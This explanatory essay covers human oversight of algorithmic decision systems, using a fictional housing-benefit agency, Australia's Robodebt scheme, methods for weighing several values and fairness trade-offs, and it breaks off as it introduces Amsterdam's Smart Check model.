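# Human intervention and continuous oversight in algorithmic decision-making

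## What is an algorithmic decision system, and where can people step in?

An algorithmic decision system consists of software that turns data about a case into a decision or recommendation, and the rules and people around that software. Public bodies and companies use such systems to assess claims for social benefits, screen job applicants, approve credit and support medical diagnosis. Between 2014 and 2019, for example, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories based on data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much support a person could get. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how European Union institutions handle personal data, has studied the Polish system and others like it. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) counts software as automated decision-making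 whether or not it uses artificial intelligence.

The technology behind these systems varies. A fixed-rule system applies conditions that officials set in advance, such as an income limit. A trained model uses a scoring formula derived from records of past cases rather than written by hand. A language-model system reads and produces text and, if its operator connects it to other software, can also carry out steps such as requesting a document or issuing a payment. The difference may matter little to the person affected, since a crude rule can misread a payslip as easily as a neural network can.

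### One claim, from form to appeal

A fictional agency pays housing benefit and receives 10,000 claims a month. One claimant works irregular shifts in a warehouse. She fills in a form with her rent, household and income, and the software adds her payroll records from the tax office and her earlier claims. A trained model converts this into a risk score from 0 to 100. A high score means the claim resembles past claims the agency found invalid. The software compares the score with a threshold, which the agency has set at 60. The agency pays claims that score below 60 and refuses the rest by letter. A claimant who is refused can appeal to an official, who reviews the file afresh.

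*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, which people often run together when they say "the algorithm" decides. At the benefits agency, the score is a prediction, and the word "refuse" on an officer's screen would be a recommendation. The recommendation becomes a decision when the agency commits to it, and the agency executes that decision by not paying the money. These steps can merge if everyone who handles the case afterwards follows the score, and the law has begun to recognise this. As *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) points out, the EU's Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* that producing a credit score can itself amount to an automated decision.

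### Where value choices enter

People make choices that affect the warehouse worker's claim long before she files it. *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models* (Fish and Stark, 2021) describes the usual procedure in machine learning: practitioners take a generic type of model, such as one that sorts cases into two classes, and add a measure of success, such as accuracy. Human values shape each of these steps, whether or not anyone discusses those values.

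One choice is which outcome the model predicts. The agency wants to know who is eligible, but its records show only whose claims past investigators found invalid. If those investigators focused on shift workers, the model will treat irregular pay as a warning sign. Another choice is which data the model uses. Monthly payroll totals can make a worker with one very good week look better paid than she is, and a record of earlier claims lets an old mistake on a form count against her for years.

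The agency must also decide which exceptions to allow. An official may think a claimant who has just left hospital obviously deserves more time to send her papers, but the software will not extend the deadline unless someone has provided for it. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system, which should alert a person, and hand the case over if necessary, when income records conflict with declared income or hardship is undocumented. It also warns that agencies tend to assume such handovers will happen, but a system without an explicit mechanism for them may process an unclear case like any other.

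That leaves the threshold and the cost of each kind of error, which are best seen in numbers. Suppose that 9,000 of the month's 10,000 claimants are eligible and 1,000 are not. (Assume too that the agency eventually learns the truth about every case, which real agencies seldom do.) The same model, with the same scores, then gives these results:

| The agency refuses claims that score | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments | All errors |
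|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or more | 1,100 | 250 | 1,350 |
| 60 or more | 400 | 450 | 850 |
| 80 or more | 100 | 700 | 800 |
| (it refuses nobody) | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Raising the threshold from 60 to 80 prevents 300 wrongful refusals but allows 250 more wrongful payments. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each error is. Let *c* be the number of wrongful payments that the agency considers as harmful as one wrongful refusal. The total harm is then *c* × (wrongful refusals) + (wrongful payments). Raising the threshold removes 300*c* of harm and adds 250, so it is worth doing when *c* exceeds 250/300, or about 0.83. Refusing nobody does less harm than a threshold of 80 when 1,000 is smaller than 100*c* + 700, which happens when *c* exceeds 3. An agency that considers leaving a family without rent money more than three times as bad as paying someone ineligible should therefore not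 let this model refuse anyone by itself.

An agency that chooses whichever threshold produces the fewest errors, here 80, is still making this judgement, because counting all errors alike sets *c* at 1. Few people who have thought about the two errors would pick that number. A better model would reduce both kinds of error at once, but some trade-off between them remains as long as the model makes mistakes.

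Companies face the same choice. Suade Labs makes software that helps banks produce the reports that regulators require. According to the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, Suade tuned its model by default to err towards false positives (flagging something that turns out not to matter) over false negatives (missing something that does). Suade then found in its own research that some users preferred the reverse, so it kept the setting adjustable.

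An agency may not be able to settle all this at the start. Fish and Stark take up an objection by the design scholars JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves to the idea that designers can first identify a value and then apply it. These scholars see a value as more like a hypothesis, which people test against the situation and revise. The agency's figure for *c* may look reasonable in a meeting but much less so when appeals come in and officials see who has gone without rent. If they are right, good intentions at the design stage are not enough, and it matters where else in the process people can still make changes.

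### The places where a person can act

People can have the widest effect at the design stage, because changing the predicted outcome, the data or the threshold alters every later claim. The next opportunity is approval before launch, when someone with authority can send the system back. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly has a deficient design and should not go into production until its developers have dealt with the risks. But the person consulted must have the power to say no. When the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the regulator applied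 the algorithm.

Once the system is running, an officer can review a claim before the decision takes effect. The process has a checkpoint if the officer must look at the case and can change its outcome. Replacing the algorithm's output with a different decision is an override. The EDPS regards this stage as potentially the most consequential for oversight, because a person can still prevent the harm. But an officer who sees one file at a time may correct the refusal of the warehouse worker's claim without learning that the model refuses shift workers in general.

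A supervisor who watches the whole system and compares refusal rates across districts or occupations may find patterns that no single file contains. These can include drift, a change after launch in the cases the system receives or in how their features relate to the right outcome. A claimant who is refused can appeal, but appeals help only those who know about them and have the time and confidence to pursue them. Someone can also withdraw the system altogether at any point. The EDPS checklist includes the question of whether operators have the authority to pause or halt an entire system, without fear of reprisal, when they suspect a systemic fault.

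*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers according to what the overseer looks at and can change. In its hospital examples, real-time oversight is a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report on one patient. Systemic oversight is a designer noticing over many cases that a model's performance is declining, and retraining it. Compliance oversight is an officer enforcing legal and contractual obligations, for instance by ordering the retraining. Overseers in one layer need a way to pass problems to another. At the benefits agency, an officer who spots three odd refusals in a week can correct those three, but only someone in charge of the model can change how it treats irregular pay.

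### In, on and over the loop

Writers on automation usually describe these arrangements in terms of a loop. A human is *in* the loop when no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. A human is *on* the loop when decisions take effect by themselves while a person watches and can intervene. Humans are *out of* the loop when nobody can intervene in individual decisions. The PDPC illustrates the last arrangement with Grab, a ride-hailing company that makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute. Nobody could check each one, and a poor match between driver and passenger does little harm, so Grab leaves the allocations to the software and reviews the model instead.

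The phrase "over the loop" has no settled meaning. The PDPC treats it as another name for "on the loop", where a person supervises the system, can take over when something unexpected happens, and can adjust parameters while the system operates. But the PDPC also applies the phrase to Suade's tuning of its model, where people set the balance between two kinds of error for all cases and don't need to watch any particular case. That is closer to choosing the agency's threshold than to monitoring the agency's claims.

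Even "in the loop" has more than one meaning. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026), which describes software for urban planners, uses "human in the loop" for a system in which the AI performs the task autonomously and passes exceptions and uncertain cases to a person. It uses "AI in the loop" when the expert does the work and the software assists. Under this definition of "human in the loop", the benefits agency could truthfully say it has one even if it paid or refused nearly every claim automatically and referred only a few dozen to its officers, but the warehouse worker, whose claim was not referred, would have reason to feel misled.

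*Humanwashing* (2026) proposes dropping the loop metaphor. It argues that loops exist in systems that keep learning from human feedback, whereas the systems that organisations deploy for consequential decisions apply a model trained earlier. The metaphor also reduces the many ways in which people and machines can share a decision to a single dimension. The paper seems correct that there is no loop when the agency decides an individual claim, since data go in, a decision comes out, and nothing feeds back into the model. Over a longer period, the agency may well have a loop if it uses overrides and successful appeals to improve the next version of the model, but someone has to arrange for that.

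### Constitutive and corrective involvement

Baum and Laux keep the familiar labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" but base them more firmly on cause and effect. Human involvement is *constitutive*, or "in the loop", when the process cannot produce an effective decision without the person's contribution. It is *corrective*, or "on the loop", when the process produces decisions by default and a person outside it can prevent, modify or override them. They compare the constitutive person to a gate and the corrective person to a switch.

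A practical way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If the agency's refusal letters go out only after an officer approves them, they wait when she is off sick. If they go out after 48 hours unless she stops them, the warehouse worker gets her refusal even when the officer is away. The officer's screen could look almost identical in both versions, and an older scale of automation, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, places them on neighbouring steps. But Baum and Laux argue that the person's causal role changes in kind between those steps.

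They further divide corrective involvement by timing. *Synchronous* involvement allows a person to intervene before a particular output takes effect, however long the delay. If the agency holds its refusals until Friday and a supervisor reviews the batch before release, for example, her involvement is synchronous. *Asynchronous* involvement means periodic review, such as a weekly audit, that changes how the system treats future cases. *Anticipatory* involvement sets limits in advance and revises them based on experience. An appeal fits this division less neatly, because it corrects an individual decision that has already taken effect.

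The same distinction explains why clicking "approve" on every case need not be oversight. At the threshold of 60, the agency refuses 950 claims a month, 400 of them wrongly. If an officer must approve each refusal but approves all 950 without examining them, a practice known as rubber-stamping, the 400 wrongful refusals still take effect, even though none could have done so without her. She may be short of time, or she may be subject to automation bias, the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants. For Baum and Laux, an overseer is someone systematically prepared for, and in a position to, monitor the operation consciously and intervene where necessary to reduce its risks substantially. Requiring the officer's approval does not by itself make her an overseer in this sense.

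Baum and Laux go further and hold that oversight is by nature corrective, so a person who is a necessary part of the process is not overseeing it in that role. This is partly a matter of labels. They accept that one person may hold both roles, and Gaube and colleagues, who include Baum and Laux, also count a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and overrides its errors as an overseer. But the practical worry behind the label is sound. Someone who has to keep the queue of claims moving has a reason not to stop it, and someone who has worked with the risk score for years may let it shape how she views claims, which weakens her as an independent check. Where one officer must do both jobs, Baum and Laux recommend adding an independent overseer at a higher level, or designing the system to show where her judgement differs from an outside benchmark.

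Three proposals for keeping algorithmic decision systems true to human values start from different points in this process. The first adds human checkpoints, where a person examines a case and has the power to change the outcome before it affects anyone. The second is continuous oversight, in which someone measures the system's behaviour and effects for as long as it runs and has a duty to act on the results. The third would have an agency judge its system on several values instead of efficiency alone, so that the 400 people wrongly refused count alongside the speed at which it clears claims.

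## How does an automated system come to put efficiency above other values?

The three proposals rest on the claim that when an organisation automates a process, efficiency takes over from the other values the process once served, even if nobody intends this. Lindebaum, Glaser and colleagues (2022) argue this in *When Algorithms Rule, Values Can Wither*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, a magazine for managers. Their main example is Robodebt, a scheme in which the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients who did not owe it.

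### Ellul's idea of technique

The argument starts from *The Technological Society* (1954), by the French philosopher Jacques Ellul. Ellul used *technique* to mean the rational pursuit of any standardised means to a desired result. A manager looking for ways to raise a factory's output is applying technique, and so is a government that runs social benefits through an algorithm. Technique does not require computers, so a paper form with a points score would also qualify.

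Building on this, Lindebaum and colleagues argue that an organisation that applies technique must measure and standardise whatever it deals with, because otherwise it has nothing to compute. But some things people value, such as friendship, justice and compassion, lose part of their meaning when someone puts a number on them. On social media, for instance, a "friend" is anyone a user has connected with, and likes stand in for closeness, so a confidant and a gym acquaintance can look the same.

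Technique also favours rational problem-solving as a way of behaving and efficiency as an aim. People who work this way get used to it and find more things to standardise, which strengthens technique further. Lindebaum and colleagues call this the "mechanization of values".

Lindebaum and colleagues argue that before automation, an official deciding benefit cases could weigh the government's wish to recover money against fairness and respect for the person concerned. When these values conflicted, she could settle the conflict differently from case to case. Once technique dominates, rationality and efficiency become the ultimate values and the others rank below them. The official's salary is also a cost, so the drive for efficiency tends to remove the person who could have objected. They conclude that managers should ask which values a technical solution puts first, instead of looking for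 a better one.

Robodebt supports the idea that values nobody measures tend to lose out. It is weaker evidence that efficiency is what wins.

### What the Australian government did

In May 2015 the Australian government adopted a budget package called Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments, which it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by recovering overpaid benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, later established how the recovery worked. Her overview of the scheme appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

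The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits, had for years compared the income that recipients declared with the income that employers reported to the tax office. Each year its staff picked out about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and strong signs of overpayment. A compliance officer checked each file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to give more precise payment details. DHS could raise a debt only after these checks.

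The new scheme covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. To achieve its savings, DHS planned to handle most cases online, with as little work by its staff as possible. It wrote to recipients and told them to explain the discrepancy on a website. If a recipient did not reply or could not explain it, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over a period and calculated a debt from the result. DHS could add a 10% penalty.

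Recipients now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the DHS website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. DHS also left the compliance division's phone number out of its letters so that people would have to respond online.

Lindebaum and colleagues write that every discrepancy led to a letter demanding repayment, but the first letter asked for an explanation. For many people this made little difference. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), about 60% of the recipients in a 2015 pilot did not respond when DHS tried to contact them. DHS had old addresses for many former recipients, who had no reason to expect a letter.

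In September 2016 DHS moved from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 letters a week. It now contacted as many people in a week as its officers had previously investigated in a year. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of everyone in the online system.

### How averaging creates a false debt

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of a financial year, or A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring that she has no earnings. Her employer reports A$26,000 to the tax office and gives the whole year as the period of employment. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight.

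The size of the debt depends on the benefit rules. Under a simplified, invented set of rules, the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and each dollar a recipient earns above A$150 reduces it by 50 cents. If she earned A$1,000, she would lose half of A$850, or A$425.

| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
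| Benefit she received | None (no claim) | A$600 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None (no claim) | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None (no claim) | A$175 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$425 |

The apparent overpayment over 13 fortnights comes to A$5,525, and a 10% penalty raises it to A$6,077.50, although she owes nothing. If her employer had reported the 13 fortnights in which she worked, the software would have assigned her A$2,000 in each and found no debt.

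Averaging can also miss a real overpayment. Someone who earns A$300 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should lose A$75 of benefit under these rules. Averaged earnings of A$150 would fall within the allowance in both fortnights, so the software would calculate no reduction.

Averaging gives the right answer when someone earns the same amount every fortnight. Before Robodebt, DHS used it occasionally, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other evidence. But Australian law based entitlement on actual fortnightly income, because the benefit was meant to help people in the fortnights when they needed it. DHS had good reason to know that averaging alone was inadequate, because its own 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand.

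### How the scheme survived, and how it ended

In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might conflict with the law. The minister, Scott Morrison, was told in a February 2015 briefing that the proposal would need new legislation. The version that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and claimed that DHS would assess income as before. The Commission found that some senior DHS officials knew this was misleading, and that Morrison, by not asking about the contradiction, allowed Cabinet to be misled.

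By January 2017 newspapers were widely reporting wrong debts. The Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Instead, ministers defended it and attacked its critics. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into the scheme, the Department of Social Services at first withheld its 2014 legal advice and then gave him a false explanation of it. He reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled some debts because averaging could not prove them, but DHS corrected only those cases. The Commission knew of a number of people who died by suicide after DHS raised debts against them. In at least two cases, relatives named the scheme as a factor.

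Two recipients sued the government in the Federal Court in 2019. In September the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government settled the second case, and the court declared that averaged tax data alone could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019 the responsible minister announced that DHS would stop raising debts based solely on averaged data. Recipients began a class action the same day. In 2020 the government promised to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel debts of A$1.751 billion, and that November it settled the class action.

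In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It made 57 recommendations, including that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body with the power to monitor and audit them. In a sealed chapter, it referred individuals for possible civil and criminal prosecution. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government accepted 56 of the recommendations in full or in principle. But an opinion article in The New Daily (2026) complained that nothing had changed on the legal framework or the monitoring body.

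### Value capture and Goodhart's law

Ellul's account does not explain how a person who cares about fairness comes to prioritize a metric. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen offers one explanation. A person begins with values that are rich or still forming, and an institution presents her with a simplified version of them, often a metric. If the simplified version comes to dominate her reasoning without any adjustment to her own circumstances, it has captured her values.

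Nguyen's main example is the *U.S. News & World Report* ranking of American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before the rankings, some schools concentrated on research and others on corporate law or on serving poor communities, and applicants had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants aimed for the highest-ranked schools. Schools that kept to unusual missions fell in the rankings and lost donations and student interest, and most gave up those missions.

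Nguyen thinks that many applicants had come to care about the ranking itself, while administrators may have kept their old values but had to pursue the ranking anyway because of bad incentives. He also allows that people can use a metric without being captured by it, if they regularly ask whether it still serves what they care about and drop it when it does not.

Robodebt looks more like a case of bad incentives than of value capture. In 2014, DHS compliance staff were under pressure to handle more cases, and senior officials knew how much the government wanted the savings. People who believed that more debts meant a fairer welfare system would have had little reason to hide averaging from Cabinet. Value capture may still explain how some junior staff behaved, but the published findings give little direct evidence of what they had come to value.

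The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The popular form of this observation, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Suppose the fictional housing agency begins to reward managers for the number of claims they refuse, on the theory that each refusal stops an ineligible claim. At a threshold of 80, the model refuses 400 claims a month, and 300 of those claimants are ineligible. At a threshold of 40, it refuses 1,850, of whom 750 are ineligible. A manager who lowers the threshold from 80 to 40 therefore more than quadruples the number of refusals that count towards her bonus without falsifying anything, while the share of refusals that are correct falls from 75% to about 41%.

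The debt count at DHS similarly stopped being a reasonable guide to the number of overpayments. Officers had previously needed to gather evidence before raising a debt, but under Robodebt, DHS could raise one because someone had not answered a letter. DHS announced that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had resulted in a debt. Critics took this to mean an error rate of 20%, which DHS denied. The real rate could have been far higher, because the 80% included people whose debts rested only on averaging.

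### Is automation to blame?

Bad incentives and bad targets existed in offices long before computers. The law schools that abandoned their missions had human administrators. From July 2015, before Robodebt's online system began, DHS staff ran a manual version, which the Commission found greatly increased the use of averaging. Putting an official back into the process achieves little if she has to apply the same unlawful rule. In early 2017 the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, added a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging, but the averaging continued.

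Measurement does not always favour efficiency either. The housing agency puts a number on its concern for families with *c*, the weight it gives to a wrongful refusal. If it sets *c* at 5, software can apply that judgement to every claim, perhaps more consistently than the agency's officers would. DHS could likewise have programmed its system never to raise a debt without evidence of actual fortnightly earnings. The Commission described the automation as "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, but a rigid system would have enforced that protection too. Lindebaum and colleagues' argument is stronger for circumstances that nobody foresaw, because the system has no rule to enforce.

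Efficiency can also help claimants. The warehouse worker needs her housing benefit before the rent is due, and money that an agency saves on simple claims can pay for more time on difficult ones. Robodebt did little of this. DHS saved its own labour by making recipients do the work, but still missed its savings target. The online system worked so badly that DHS had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to answer enquiries. The Commission could not establish how many debts were too small to cover the cost of collecting them. By early 2017, stopping would have been cheaper and kinder, but the government put a promised saving and its own reputation ahead of efficiency.

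Commentators disagree about what was at fault in Robodebt. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun summarised the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop", although he noted that Robodebt was not technically AI. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, blamed people for misjudging what the machine could do. Carney, a former tribunal member who cancelled a Robodebt debt himself, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that reforms aimed at automated decisions do little about the more powerful structural causes of such harm.

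The unlawful policy was the root of the failure. Averaging would still have been unlawful without the online system, and the manual version was already producing false debts. Under a lawful rule, DHS could have used software to find discrepancies and then asked employers for the missing details. Many recipients would still have found the website hard to use, but they would not have received debts based on invented income. Automation let DHS apply the policy to 20,000 people a week and removed the officers who used to look for evidence before raising a debt.

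### Would the remedies have worked?

Lindebaum and colleagues offer managers three principles. The first is to beware of proxies, measurable stand-ins such as averaged income for real income. The second is to beware of scaling effects. If every lender adopts the same credit score, for example, a borrower with an unfair score cannot go elsewhere. The third is to "strategically insert human interventions" into algorithmic decisions, for which they cite the officers who checked the most extreme discrepancies before Robodebt.

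Lindebaum and colleagues' remaining principle is to evaluate systems against multiple values. This requires pilots and repeated tests in realistic conditions before launch, as well as audits of the model, random samples of its output and the fairness of the whole process. Staff should regularly check a percentage of the automated demands, and people who object should be able to reach a human. The researchers accept that some systems will then never go into use because they are too risky.

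Continuous oversight is not a separate principle in the article, though regular checks by staff come close to it. Vern Glaser, one of the four authors, addresses it more directly in the University of Alberta's *Study sheds light on the dark side of AI* (2023), warning that organisations tend to introduce algorithmic decision-making once "and then let it go".

Lindebaum and colleagues believe these safeguards would very likely have prevented Robodebt. That seems too confident, because DHS had versions of several of them. It ran a pilot in 2015, but a manager stopped the draft briefing on the results from going to the head of DHS. According to the Attorney-General's Department, a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, raised concerns with her superiors in 2016 and wrote to the head of DHS in January 2017, who failed to engage with her concerns. Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and some won,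 but DHS did not apply the tribunal's reasoning to anyone else. These safeguards produced the right warnings but failed because the people who received the warnings could ignore them and had reasons to do so.

An evaluation against several values could fail in the same way, and vague values would weaken it further. Ministers defended Robodebt in moral terms, as a way of recovering taxpayers' money from people who did not deserve it. An evaluator told to check for "fairness" might have approved the scheme because it applied one formula to everyone, or rejected it because DHS had no evidence for many of the debts. A requirement that DHS prove a recipient's actual earnings in each fortnight would have left much less room for argument.

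## How can a system be judged on several values at once?

To judge a system on several values, an agency has to state what it will check for each value and decide what to do when the results favour different systems. Four methods are common: adding up weighted scores, setting a minimum for each value, ranking the values in strict priority, and finding the systems that no other system beats on every value. These methods can lead to different choices even when everyone accepts the same measurements.

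The fictional housing agency is choosing between three designs for its claims system. Design A decides nearly every claim automatically, B passes doubtful claims to an officer, and C has an officer gather more evidence before any refusal. The agency scores each design from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) on efficiency, correct treatment of eligible claimants, and equal treatment of shift workers and other claimants.

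| Design | Efficiency | Correct treatment | Equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.85 |

### Weights, floors and priorities

A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by a number for the importance of that value and adds the results. The agency's figure for *c*, the relative harm of a wrongful refusal, was a weight of this kind. Depending on the weights, any of the three designs can win:

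| Weights (efficiency / correct / equal) | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.53 | A |
| one third each | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.68 | B |
| 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.76 | C |

If correct and equal treatment split the remaining weight equally, C wins when efficiency has a weight below about 0.29, A wins above about 0.45, and B wins in between. Working out these ranges can spare officials an unnecessary argument, since two who want to give efficiency weights of 0.32 and 0.42 would both choose B.

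The result also depends on how the scores are scaled. Analysts often rescale them so that the worst option on each value gets 0 and the best gets 1. If the agency does this, A, B and C average 0.33, 0.61 and 0.67 with equal weights, and C ranks first instead of B. The ranking changes because the scores for correct and equal treatment originally covered a narrower range than those for efficiency, so stretching them gave those values more influence.

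In a weighted sum, a very good result on one value can make up for a bad one on another, so A can win even though it treats eligible claimants poorly. A *floor* prevents this. If the agency requires at least 0.7 on both correct treatment and equal treatment, A fails, B and C pass, and B wins on efficiency. Floors suit duties that an agency should not trade away, such as the requirement that the Australian government prove a recipient's actual earnings before raising a debt. But someone still has to choose the level. With a floor of 0.75 for equal treatment, only C would pass. With 0.9, none of the designs would, and then the agency should not automate the task in any of these ways.

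*Strict priority* ranks the values and compares options on the top one, using lower values only to break ties. A wins if efficiency comes first, and C wins if either of the other values does. This method is usually too rigid. If correct treatment came first, a design scoring 0.91 on it and 0.05 on efficiency would beat C, although claimants might wait months for their rent. The agency could soften the rule by treating differences of up to 0.1 as ties. B and C would then tie on correct treatment, and B would win if efficiency came next.

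The remaining method uses no weights or rankings. An option belongs to the *Pareto front* if no other option is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. A, B and C belong to it. A fourth design, D, with scores of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.7, does not, because B is better on efficiency and correct treatment and equal on the third value. The agency can discard D whatever its priorities, but the method does not determine which of the other three it should adopt.

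The front can also contain reasonable compromises that a weighted sum never selects. Suppose design E scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.55. No other design beats it on every value. But the averages of A's and B's scores (0.75, 0.65 and 0.6) are all higher than E's scores, so at least one of A and B gets a higher total than E, whatever the weights. An agency that sets minimum scores of 0.55 for correct and equal treatment and then maximises efficiency would choose E.

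With trained models, there can be far more than three designs to choose from. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) describes software that can list large numbers of models with nearly the same accuracy, so that an organisation can pick one that is fairer or easier to explain. The housing agency would probably do best to combine the methods. It could discard designs like D, apply floors where the law or a basic duty sets a minimum, and then debate the designs that remain.

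### When two kinds of fairness conflict

A single score for equal treatment hides a further choice of how to measure it, since there are many measures and some are incompatible. One example is the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, and both sides' figures were correct.

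Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained why with one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- *p* is the base rate, the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true (they reoffend, or their claim is invalid).
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people for whom it is true.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool fails to flag.
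- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags anyway.

The equation follows from counting people. If half of 1,000 claimants are ineligible, a model with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 flags 70% of the 500 ineligible claimants, or 350 people. These make up 70% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people in total, of whom 150 are eligible. Since there are 500 eligible claimants, the false-positive rate is 30%.

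In another group of 1,000, only a fifth are ineligible. With the same PPV and FNR, the model correctly flags 140 of the 200 ineligible claimants and wrongly flags 60 of the 800 eligible ones, a false-positive rate of 7.5%. Eligible claimants in the group with the higher base rate are therefore four times as likely to be flagged, although flagged claimants are equally likely to be ineligible in both groups. The agency could lower that group's false-positive rate to 7.5% and keep the PPV at 0.7, but the model would then miss 82.5% of the group's ineligible claimants.

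In the Florida data that ProPublica used, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPVs and false-negative rates were equal for the two groups, this difference alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The equation takes the base rates as given, but official records of reoffending depend on whom the police arrest, so part of the difference may come from policing.

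*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores instead of yes-or-no flags, using three conditions. *Calibration* requires that, for example, 30% of the people in each group who score 0.3 have the outcome. *Balance for the positive class* requires that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and *balance for the negative class* requires the same for people who don't have it.

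Calibration and the two balance conditions can all hold only if the groups' base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. To see why, let *x* be the average score of people with the outcome and *y* the average score of people without it. If both balance conditions hold, *x* and *y* are the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, *p*, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to *y*/(1 − *x*) = *p*/(1 − *p*). The left side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* is 1 and *y* is 0. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that this result applies however the scores are produced, so an agency cannot avoid the conflict by replacing its model with officials.

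How much this matters in practice depends on how exact the equality has to be. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) note that practitioners may accept a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points. Using mathematical analysis and five real datasets, they found that many possible models come close to equality in PPV, false-positive rate and false-negative rate at once, even when base rates differ moderately. In the housing example, base rates of 45% and 40% would give false-positive rates of about 24.5% and 20%, within a 5-point tolerance. Base rates of 50% and 20% would give a gap of 22.5 points in false-positive rates.

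Some combinations of fairness measures can also be satisfied exactly. In *Maximal Fairness*, Defrance and De Bie (2023) looked for the largest sets of common measures that a system can satisfy together and found 12, seven with two measures and five with three. An agency therefore has more options than the word "impossible" suggests, but deciding how large a gap to tolerate is still a value judgement. If eligible shift workers are wrongly refused at a rate 5 percentage points higher than the other group, that means 50 extra wrongful refusals for every 1,000 of them.

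### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to satisfy several values with a model called Smart Check, which it began designing in 2019. The model was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, a task caseworkers had done until then. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined it with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents their findings, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives a more technical account.

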